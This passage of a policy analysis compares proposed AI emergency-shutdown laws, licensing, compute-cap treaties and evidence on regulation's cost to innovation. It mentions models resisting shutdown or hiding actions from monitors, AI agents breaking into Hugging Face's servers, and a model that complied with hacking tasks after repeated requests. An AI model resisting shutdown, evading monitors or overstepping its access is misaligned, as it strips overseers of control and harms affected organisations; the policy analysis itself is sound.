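Several bills would replace this kind of improvisation with a written procedure, but none had become law by early December 2026. The EU already has a similar power.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Proof required | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from developing, deploying or internally using a model | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding with its factual basis | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | Hearing at the department; a federal court after the final order |
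| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce must persuade the judge | Unclear | A judge decides before any suspension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | A determination, with no stated standard | No end date | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours; an appeals court within 60 days |
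| EU AI Act | Non-compliance, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | Documents and the Commission's own evaluation | No fixed limit | EU courts |

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed procedure. Before issuing a provisional order, the Commerce Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent. Once the order is served, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed any number of times, as long as the Secretary makes a new finding each time.

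At the hearing, the department must show the developer the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary appoints the hearing officer, so the department is reviewing its own decision. No court may consider a provisional order until the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. In the example, the developer would have been shut down for six weeks before a judge could look at the facts. Even then, the judge could overturn the order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary, so a lawful order based on defensible reasoning would stand even if the judge thought it was wrong.

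The June controls lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could have imposed the same controls for that long without any court examining the evidence. The developer and the public would still have been better off than in June, because the order would have had to describe the danger, state the criteria for lifting it and name any correction that would solve the problem. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The department would not have had to publish the order, but it would have had to publish its reasons for rescinding it, with redactions where needed.

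An order could also be much narrower than a total shutdown. The Secretary could restrict certain customers or uses, or suspend a model only until it had a specified safeguard. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by renaming the model and retraining it slightly. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

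### What counts as imminent?

The FRONTIER Act's definitions make its trigger easier to meet than its wording suggests. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of several kinds of disaster, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion that Anthropic uses. An *imminent* catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but does not require the disaster to be close. A Secretary could argue that a model already on the market presents such a risk if someone might use it to build a weapon in two years. A court might reject that reading because it would make the word "imminent" almost meaningless. Congress could avoid the argument by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

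Anthropic's draft covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. On the reported wording, a model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent might fall outside Anthropic's version. The company may think that a model is much more likely to help kill large numbers of people with biological weapons than with the others, but that is a weak reason to leave the others out of an emergency power.

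Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the government may act only after an incident has occurred. The bill, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, covers unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, both lower thresholds than in the other two proposals. It also covers incidents that need not hurt anyone, such as a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down or hiding an action from a monitoring system. A model that concealed a trivial mistake from a monitor could technically give Homeland Security grounds for an order. However, the bill requires the response to be proportionate to the incident, which might mean slowing the model down or disabling one of its abilities.

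Under the bill, the company rather than the government carries out the order, on the company's own servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Officials then check compliance through records, audits and inspections. The company must also preserve the model's weights so that investigators can study what went wrong.

Only the FRONTIER Act clearly lets the government stop a model from being built. The actions listed in the AI Kill Switch Act mostly concern running a model and giving people access to it, and Anthropic's draft reportedly includes a power to block release or use. The difference matters for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which involved a model OpenAI had not released.

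### Who should decide?

Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in requiring the Commerce Department to convince a judge on the federal district court in Washington before a model is suspended. Some of the evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The FRONTIER Act also gives its licensed evaluators 72 hours. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal department and official from suspending a model.

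Anthropic's proposal would regulate Anthropic itself, and four months before it became public, the government had shut down the company's best models without a hearing. Review by a judge would have given Anthropic the protection it lacked. Congress should therefore not treat the draft as neutral advice, but Anthropic's interest doesn't make the idea a bad one, since a judge would protect its competitors just as well. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

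The FRONTIER Act also has an exclusivity clause that makes it the only way for the federal government, including the president, to suspend a model, but the clause applies only to actions taken wholly or substantially because a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could send the June letter again and cite foreign access to advanced technology, or give no details of their concern, as Anthropic says happened the first time. Anthropic would then have to prove that imminent catastrophe was the real reason before it could use the clause, and the government could reply that export control has its own purposes. If Congress wants to prevent a repeat of the June letter, the clause should cover any order that disables a frontier model for most of its users, whatever the stated reason.

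It also matters who decides, and the FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to one political appointee, the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary must consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. Commerce has the technical staff, but it also promotes American industry and grants the export licences that chip companies depend on. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have begun investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions in a case about restricted chips. Whatever the investigation finds, the power to switch off one AI company's products is worth a great deal to its competitors and suppliers.

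### Europe's power and the Senate's talks

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one may face a fine. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments offered there binding.

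This process is slower than the one in either American bill, and it probably suits a model with inadequate safeguards better than one that is attacking a hospital. It also covers only the European market, so the Commission could keep a model out of the EU's 27 countries while the developer kept training it in California and selling it everywhere else. The Commission does not appear to have used this power.

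US senators have been discussing a duty of care for frontier developers, which would oblige them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Courts usually enforce such a duty through lawsuits after someone has been hurt. A court can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, but a law would need to say who could ask for such an order and how strong their evidence must be. Such a law might resemble Anthropic's draft, except that the judge would decide whether the developer had been careless rather than whether catastrophe was near. A careful developer can still build a dangerous model, so a duty of care would not replace an emergency power.

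### How fast does an order need to be?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, doubts that a government kill switch would help in an emergency. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials are very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions and far more likely to use it in the wrong ways. He also fears that companies would treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing on safety.

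The Hugging Face breach supports his first point. OpenAI took nine days to connect the main intrusion to its own agents, and no official could have ordered it to stop agents it did not know were responsible. In an attack that lasts hours, the developer's monitoring will nearly always matter more than the government's powers. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a working shutdown capability is therefore more useful than the shutdown order itself, because the company can use that capability without asking anyone.

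But some dangers last for weeks. A developer may refuse to withdraw a profitable model after evaluators find that it can help design a pathogen, or it may dispute the finding in good faith. In either case, someone other than the developer must be able to decide whether to withdraw it, and a few days' delay could matter. It is hard to believe that a six-week wait for a judge is also necessary.

In similar emergencies, a federal judge can already grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. The order can last up to 14 days and can usually be extended once. Congress could combine this with the FRONTIER Act by letting the Secretary suspend a model immediately for, say, seven days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge found substantial evidence for it. The judge could examine classified material in private, with security clearance arrangements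 and an independent technical adviser. If this had been the law in June, a judge would have seen the government's evidence by the 19th, 11 days before the controls ended.

Under this arrangement, a judge may get a technical question wrong and release a dangerous model, since few judges know how to read an evaluation of hacking skills. But the Secretary could return with better evidence, and the developer would have little reason to ignore the problem while the case was pending. Shutting down a safe model can also do harm. By late June 2026 many companies had built these models into their own software, and an abrupt shutdown can break a customer's security tools as well as its chatbot. The AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider this danger when it writes its rules, including ways to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version.

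Involving a judge also makes it harder, though not impossible, to use these orders for political ends. An administration that dislikes a company can still threaten an order in private, and the company may give in to avoid the publicity. Written reasons, automatic copies to Congress and a short time limit make such a threat less credible. The AI Kill Switch Act has the weakest protection against political use. Its orders have no end date, and if Homeland Security does not answer a request for reconsideration within five days, the request fails. The appeals court can review the order, but the bill does not require it to act quickly.

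### Requiring approval first

All of these powers let a developer proceed until the government objects, whereas a licensing system makes the developer wait for approval. The difference matters most when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, because uncertainty makes it harder to justify suspending a model but easier to withhold a licence.

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic directive, told agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

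The American AI Security Act would make the review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

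This comes close to a licence, but the developer may go ahead with the release if the agency misses its deadline. That is a sensible protection against indefinite delays caused by understaffing or quiet political pressure. But if the agency can't finish its reviews on time, for instance because several companies submit models in the same month, some models may reach the public with little scrutiny.

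Compliance would be easy to verify, because a release is public and the agency would have the model. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government in this work. It is harder to say what the bill would stop. Thirty days of expert testing might well reveal that a model is good at hacking, but it is less likely to find every way around the safeguards, since millions of users will try things that the testers did not. A model could pass its review and still end up in the same situation as Fable 5 in June, so licensing reduces the need for a suspension power but does not remove it.

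The review would also come too late for models that a company uses only internally. Belfield's proposed approval before a training run would cover them, but officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would require only registration. A large developer could not build or run a frontier model without paying a fee and filing an annual statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete statement. The contacts would let the government reach a developer in an emergency, for example if the Commerce Department needed to serve an urgent order.

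### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go beyond requiring approval and prohibit superintelligence, which usually means a system much better than people at almost all intellectual work. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes such bans among the ideas with emerging bipartisan support, although the firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

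People who support a ban argue that the other powers work only if a government can still act after a model proves dangerous. A government can suspend a model that helps criminals, but it may be unable to suspend one that is better than its developers at hacking and persuasion and acts to avoid being switched off. If such a model is a realistic prospect, a government that waits for evidence of imminent catastrophe will act too late. Opponents can reply that nobody has shown that such a system is near, and that a ban would give up medical and scientific benefits to prevent a danger that may never arrive.

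A ban on superintelligence would be hard to enforce because the term describes what a finished system can do, so a developer could break the law without knowing it until testing began. Developers and regulators would also disagree about whether a system counts as superintelligent if it beats people at mathematics and programming but fails at other work. An enforceable ban therefore has to prohibit something that inspectors can observe before the system is finished. The usual choice is a limit on training compute. Supporters of such a limit generally want a treaty, because a national limit would stop only that country's developers.

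### Treaty caps from 10^24 to 10^27

The strict training caps in treaty proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference that affects both what a treaty would stop and how intrusive its inspections would have to be.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. It would mainly stop the next generation of the largest models, and possibly some 2026 models if their developers have kept pace with the trend. At the prices in the earlier examples, a run at the cap would cost roughly $700 million to $1.4 billion, so the cap would restrict very few companies.

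A cap of 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. It would end the training of new frontier models and of many ordinary commercial ones. A permitted run would cost about $1 million. Neither cap would remove models that already exist, so a treaty would also need rules on whether companies could keep running them and how much more they could train them.

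Verification depends on how many chips a cheat would need. At the effective speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100, the number needed to reach each cap within a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) is:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 79 chips

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 79,000 chips

A cluster of 79,000 chips needs roughly 100 megawatts of electricity. Intelligence agencies could find it from power contracts, construction or satellite images, and a treaty body could put inspectors in each building. Seventy-nine chips fit in ten ordinary servers in a rented room, so to enforce the lower cap, governments would have to know where nearly all advanced chips are, including those already sold, and check that owners had not combined small groups of them.

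Large data centres that serve customers lawfully would also be a problem under the lower cap. A cluster of 25,000 chips performs about 10^19 operations a second, so it could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in 28 hours. A monthly inspection would probably miss it. The treaty body would need on-site equipment that continuously distinguishes training from inference, and a way to assure the owner that the equipment was not being used to steal business secrets. At the higher cap, the same cluster would need more than three years, which leaves plenty of time for ordinary inspections.

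Better algorithms would weaken either cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 will match today's run of 10^27 in a little over six years. If it falls sixfold a year, that will take just under four. Starting with the strictest cap instead of the loosest therefore delays a given capability by four to six years, unless the treaty also lowers the cap over time or restricts research into more efficient training. Restricting research would be much harder to verify, since a new method can be a few pages of mathematics.

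Due process is also weaker under a treaty than under any of the domestic bills. A company whose training run exceeds the cap could have a harmless model and no chance to prove it, because a cap is meant to avoid arguments about individual models. Governments might accept that for a few dozen enormous sites. But inspecting rented rooms with 80 chips would affect universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and would require far stronger evidence of danger than governments have published so far.

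## What do the rules cost, and do they slow innovation?

The American and European laws in force don't require permission to train a model, so they affect innovation mainly through cost and delay. Developers must pay for staff, evaluators and lawyers, and may have to release a model later than they planned. Founders may decide not to start a company, or investors may decide not to fund it. If small companies bear a heavier burden than large ones, a few developers will end up with more of the market. Each effect requires separate evidence, because a law that is cheap to follow can still cause long delays, and costs that are negligible for OpenAI can put a start-up out of business.

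### The price of compliance

The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the policy nonprofit The Future Society, estimates the cost of complying with a strict draft of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the estimate includes about €362,500 for five extra staff to run evaluations for three months at San Francisco salaries, €101,000 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. It assumes that larger models need longer evaluations but no more paperwork.

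The last two columns of the table compare the totals with the price of renting chips for one successful pre-training run. That price comes from the earlier cost examples, and one euro is counted as one dollar.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | Share of investment, by The Future Society's count | Chip rental for one run | Compliance cost as a share of rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.8 million | 1.34% | $0.7–1.4 million | 60–120% |
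| 10^25 FLOP | €1.0 million | 0.42% | $7–14 million | 7–14% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.4 million | 0.07% | $70–140 million | 1–2% |

The Future Society calls the compliance costs negligible because it compares them with the cost of buying all the hardware, plus a year's pay for half of OpenAI's 2022 workforce. A start-up that rents its chips and employs ten people invests far less, and the same compliance work could cost it as much as the training run. The laws' compute thresholds mostly prevent this by exempting such companies from the heavier duties.

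These are rough estimates from The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules. They predate the final Act and its Code of Practice, and they exclude spending on security, which could be large. But they would have to be far too low for compliance costs to matter to a leading developer. Compliance for five models a year at €1.4 million each would cost €7 million, while renting the hardware of one of the five largest American developers would cost between $11 billion and $30 billion. Even if compliance cost 20 times the estimate, it would be only about 1% of the cost of renting the hardware.

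According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code gives no cost figure, only a statement that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that big companies could mostly meet that draft's heaviest requirements. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that the few companies able to build frontier models can absorb the cost of a safety case and the legal uncertainty.

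Several higher estimates concern a different part of the AI Act, its rules for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring. The European Commission's impact assessment put the extra cost at 6–10% of investment in such a system, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or as much as 17% of development costs. Germany's Federal Statistical Office expected costs of about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards. A start-up that builds hiring software on someone else's model may well face these costs, but the estimates are not evidence about rules for frontier developers.

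The European estimates also don't show what it costs to comply with the American state laws, which require different documents. As an illustration, if a large developer needed ten full-time staff at $400,000 each to meet California's and New York's duties, plus $2 million a year for lawyers and evaluators, it would spend $6 million a year. That is at most 0.05% of what the largest developers' hardware would cost to rent, and 0.4% of the budget of the hypothetical start-up that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI. It would be 30% of a laboratory's $20 million budget, but neither state's law would cover that laboratory.

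### Delays and withheld products

Delay can easily cost more than paperwork. If a safety investigation left a tenth of a leading developer's chips idle for a week, the unused capacity would be worth roughly $21 million to $58 million at rental prices. If a government review postponed a model expected to earn $2 billion a year by 30 days, it would delay about $164 million in revenue. The developer would lose less than that, because some customers would buy the older model or wait.

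Transparency rules need not cause such delays, because a developer can write most of a report while still testing the model. But a compulsory review before release could delay a model. The American AI Security Act would allow the government up to 60 days for its review, a third of the six-month lead that closed models sometimes have over open ones.

Technology companies have repeatedly delayed AI products in Europe, but the best-known early cases had little to do with the AI Act:

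- In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks.
- Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, two months after launching it in most of the world, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator.
- In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts.
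- In the same month Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from EU users that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta were dealing with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Apple's explanation deserves some scepticism, because the company was fighting the Commission over the competition law at the time, and withholding a product can turn customers against a regulator.

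A later delay would be better evidence that the AI Act holds up releases if the company had released the same model elsewhere, could name the duty in the Act that caused the delay, and had no privacy or competition dispute over the product. If a company cites only "regulatory uncertainty", readers can't tell which of these laws it means. The June 2026 order cut European customers off from frontier models for almost three weeks, but it was an American export control.

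### Why French firms stay small

Some of the best evidence on thresholds comes from French labour law. A company with 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied how these requirements affect innovation, using tax and patent records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data.

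A firm just below the line has an unusually strong reason not to grow, because the new duties apply to the whole firm and not only to its latest employee. In the economists' model, the duties act like a 2.6% tax on all profit once a firm reaches 50 employees. With their illustrative settings, a firm of that size sells about 14 products. Suppose each product earns €100,000. A firm with 13 products that invents one more will gain:

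€100,000 − 2.6% × €1,400,000 = €63,600

A firm just below the threshold loses more than a third of the reward for its new product. In the same settings, a firm's rate of innovation depends on the square of the expected gain, so this firm's rate falls by about 60%. Firms well above the threshold lose only about 5%, and the tax does not yet affect whether firms far below the threshold decide to innovate.

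The data fit this pattern. The share of firms with patents generally rises with size, but drops suddenly just below 50 employees. Firms near the threshold might differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also examined how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Most innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. Britain and the United States have no comparable jump in labour regulation at 50 employees, and their data show no similar flattening above that size.

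Aghion and colleagues estimate that the regulation reduces innovation by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss is confined to incremental patents, because a firm that is going to pass 50 employees anyway prefers an invention big enough to take it well beyond that number. The estimate covers only costs, and they say the rules could still bring net benefits if society values job security highly enough.

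### What this means for AI thresholds

California's revenue threshold resembles the French one because crossing it brings heavier duties across a developer's whole business. Suppose these duties cost $6 million a year and the developer keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would need another $20 million in revenue to pay for them. A company might therefore prefer revenue of $499 million over $510 million, but not over $600 million. If its revenue doubled every year, it would grow from $500 million to $520 million in about three weeks. The French firms grow slowly and may stay near their threshold for years.

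A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A European developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it by a tenth to stay under the 10^25 threshold, saving perhaps €1 million in compliance work and getting a slightly weaker model. If many developers did this, models would cluster just below the threshold. Little innovation would be lost, but the regulator would learn less about several mid-sized developers' models. A developer that needs 10^26 FLOP to compete with the leaders would not shrink its run to avoid the threshold.

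Legislators can weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold by adding duties in steps, so that no single step is expensive. The Frontier Act's tiers partly do this. Regulators can also watch models just below a threshold more closely, since a cluster there would suggest that developers were avoiding it.

The finding about incremental patents is a weaker guide, because other researchers cited by Aghion and colleagues found the opposite. They compared subsidiaries of multinational companies and found that employment law reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. Some studies of American states found that stronger employment protection increased innovation. The French results are convincing evidence of how firms behave near a regulatory threshold, but they can't be used to predict which kind of AI research a safety law would discourage.

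### Venture investment after the GDPR

The GDPR, which became enforceable on 25 May 2018, shows how a law can affect young companies when it has no threshold that exempts them. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman measured its effect on venture investment by comparing the change in European deals with the change in American deals over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If deals rose 5% in America and fell 15% in Europe, for instance, the estimated effect of the law would be a drop of roughly 20 points. This estimate is valid only if the two markets would have moved together without the law.

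According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to those in American ventures, based on data from January 2014 to April 2019. The fall was 34% for early-stage deals and about 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American investment boom is less likely to explain them. The effects were largest in the first six months, and only some of them lasted through the next six.

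Much of the decline seems to have come from foreign investors. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. Deals by European investors fell by an estimated 12.98%, but this was not statistically significant. American investors also became more willing to join deals led by Europeans, who presumably understood the law better and could watch the company more closely.

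A revised version of the same paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), tests whether the gap between data-heavy industries and other industries changed more in Europe than in America. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Financing rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in data-heavy industries, relative to the others. The result is narrower than the 2021 figure but more credible, and still large.

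Some of the money may have moved to other start-ups. Investment in European companies working on privacy and security rose by 50% after the GDPR, according to IAPP's *Academic report*, which summarises press coverage of the earlier study.

### The dispute over the missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports a more dramatic result. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and that the arrival of new apps fell by 47.2%.

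The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, so the losses included apps that would have become popular as well as the many that attract few users. Developers apparently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so higher costs discourage good ones along with bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32%, not counting any value they place on better privacy.

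In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (University of Oxford, 2022), privacy researchers disputed the result. They pointed out that Google had begun a major purge of low-quality apps in December 2017, so the study may have measured the effect of the purge rather than the GDPR. The study also has no control group, because the GDPR applies to any app with European users and almost every app could have some.

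This criticism is strongest for the apps that disappeared. The number of available apps peaked in the last quarter of 2017, before the GDPR took effect. Under Janßen and colleagues' theory, developers would withdraw weak apps when the law began to apply, not earlier, so any withdrawals at the start of 2018 are more consistent with Google's purge.

Their finding about new apps is harder to dismiss. Entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, and Google's purge can't have caused that. Developers who knew the law was coming had reason to stop launching apps before May 2018. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch an app because of the GDPR, and one in seven had removed one. Still, something else, such as a saturated market, could have affected both stores, so without a control group the 47.2% is better read as an upper estimate.

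### Frontier rules compared with the GDPR

The GDPR applies to a two-person app company as well as to Google, and it restricted the use of personal data, which many start-ups depended on for advertising revenue. Laws for frontier developers exempt nearly all start-ups and mostly require tests and reports, so they should deter far fewer people from starting a company. A figure like 26% would therefore be a poor forecast of the effect of California's SB 53.

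Compliance costs are closer to training costs for the EU's basic duties, which begin at about 10^23 FLOP. A training run of that size costs roughly $70,000 to $140,000 in chip rental. The European Commission once estimated that the technical documentation for a high-risk system would cost €20,000 to €30,000, according to The Future Society. If documenting a small general-purpose model cost the same, it would add between 14% and 43% to the price of the run. That could make a small developer give up, and as with apps, the models lost might include promising ones.

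Uncertainty may do more damage than these sums suggest. American investors pulled back from Europe partly because they didn't know what would count as compliance with the GDPR. The AI Act raises similar questions, and the Digital Omnibus postponed some of them by moving one group of high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" and left excessive demands in place. An investor considering a hiring-software company must now wait longer to learn what the law requires. This uncertainty comes from the rules on AI uses, so abolishing the duties for frontier models would not remove it.

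The effects of the AI Act and SB 53 will be harder to measure than those of the GDPR. The GDPR studies used investment data from more than four years before enforcement began and about a year or more after. Neither SB 53 nor the Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models has been in effect for a full year. There are also too few frontier developers to repeat the GDPR studies' comparisons, which covered thousands of start-ups. The enormous growth in AI investment could also hide a moderate effect.

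The AI Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, so a developer gains little by moving from Paris to San Francisco if it keeps its European customers. Researchers who look only for companies leaving Europe may therefore miss the Act's effect altogether. They should also count withheld products and track how much foreign investors put into companies near the thresholds.

### Do large developers gain from regulation?

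In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A large AI developer might support expensive tests because its smaller rivals can't afford them. The Future Society estimates that the proportional burden on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is almost 20 times that on one trained with 10^26. If every developer had the same duties, the largest would have a clear advantage.

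The usual reply is that frontier laws exempt smaller rivals. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, a start-up below both the revenue and spending thresholds would have no duties, while Anthropic would have all of them, so it is hard to argue that the framework was written to crush start-ups.

But most start-ups pose little threat to a leading developer. Its real challengers are companies just large enough to be covered by the rules, such as the invented start-up. A fixed cost of $6 million is 0.4% of that start-up's AI spending, compared with 0.05% of the invented giant's $12 billion. Even so, 0.4% is unlikely to decide which company wins. The need to rent or buy billions of dollars' worth of chips keeps out far more competitors than the cost of complying does.

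Requiring a licence or a long review before release would be riskier for competition. An established developer can sell its existing model while it waits, but a challenger whose only product is awaiting approval may earn nothing. Large developers also have more staff to meet officials and comment on drafts, so they can influence details that outsiders barely notice. That is a reason to check who proposed a definition, though a company's support for a rule does not prove that the rule will help it.

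The best measurements again come from the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, whose work Janßen and colleagues cite, found that in the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer outside services for advertising, analytics and similar tasks when serving European visitors. The market for these services became 17% more concentrated because sites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted in advertising. The AI market could shift similarly if business customers decide that a well-known developer is the safest legal choice. Thresholds would not prevent this, since customers might avoid an exempt developer because it publishes no safety reports.

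### Does regulation build trust?

Supporters of regulation argue that it can increase innovation. A hospital may be more willing to buy an AI system if the law requires the developer to test the underlying model and disclose its limits. A company that builds on the model can use the developer's documentation instead of running every test itself. The Future Society warned in 2023 that a lack of guarantees for general-purpose models could stifle innovation by the businesses that build on them.

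It is plausible that regulation increases the use of AI by building trust, but this claim needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that regulation hurts innovation. A good study would check whether customers with access to regulated models bought more AI or built more products than similar customers without access. Surveys in which people say they would trust regulated AI are much weaker evidence, because people often don't buy what they say they would.

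The GDPR is a discouraging example. It was supposed to give people confidence in how companies handled their data and to replace different national rules with a single set, but venture investment in the EU fell relative to other regions, at least at first. However, Janßen and colleagues mention studies in which the customers who remained after the GDPR became more valuable, enough to offset the loss of others. The growth in privacy start-ups is also real innovation, though some of it consists of helping other companies comply.

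Uniform rules are easier to defend for AI in the United States, where a developer may soon have to follow several state laws at once. A shared report format would save money without lowering any standard. But it would save at most the cost of the duplicate work, which is small for a leading developer.

The most promising argument is that rules can prevent expensive incidents. If a law had required OpenAI to monitor its tests before the Hugging Face breach, and the monitoring had worked, the company might have saved far more than it spent on compliance. One incident isn't enough to tell how often this would happen. The argument also supports only rules that prevent incidents. A monitoring duty might do so, but a late training-data summary would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face's servers.

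## What do restrictions do to open models and academic research?

An open-weight developer can't perform some duties because it can't monitor, filter or withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. Publishing a dangerous model therefore creates a permanent risk of misuse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

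Users may not even need to remove the safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times and it complied. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Open weights also have benefits that closed models can't fully match. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of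 SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

### SB 1047 and other people's copies

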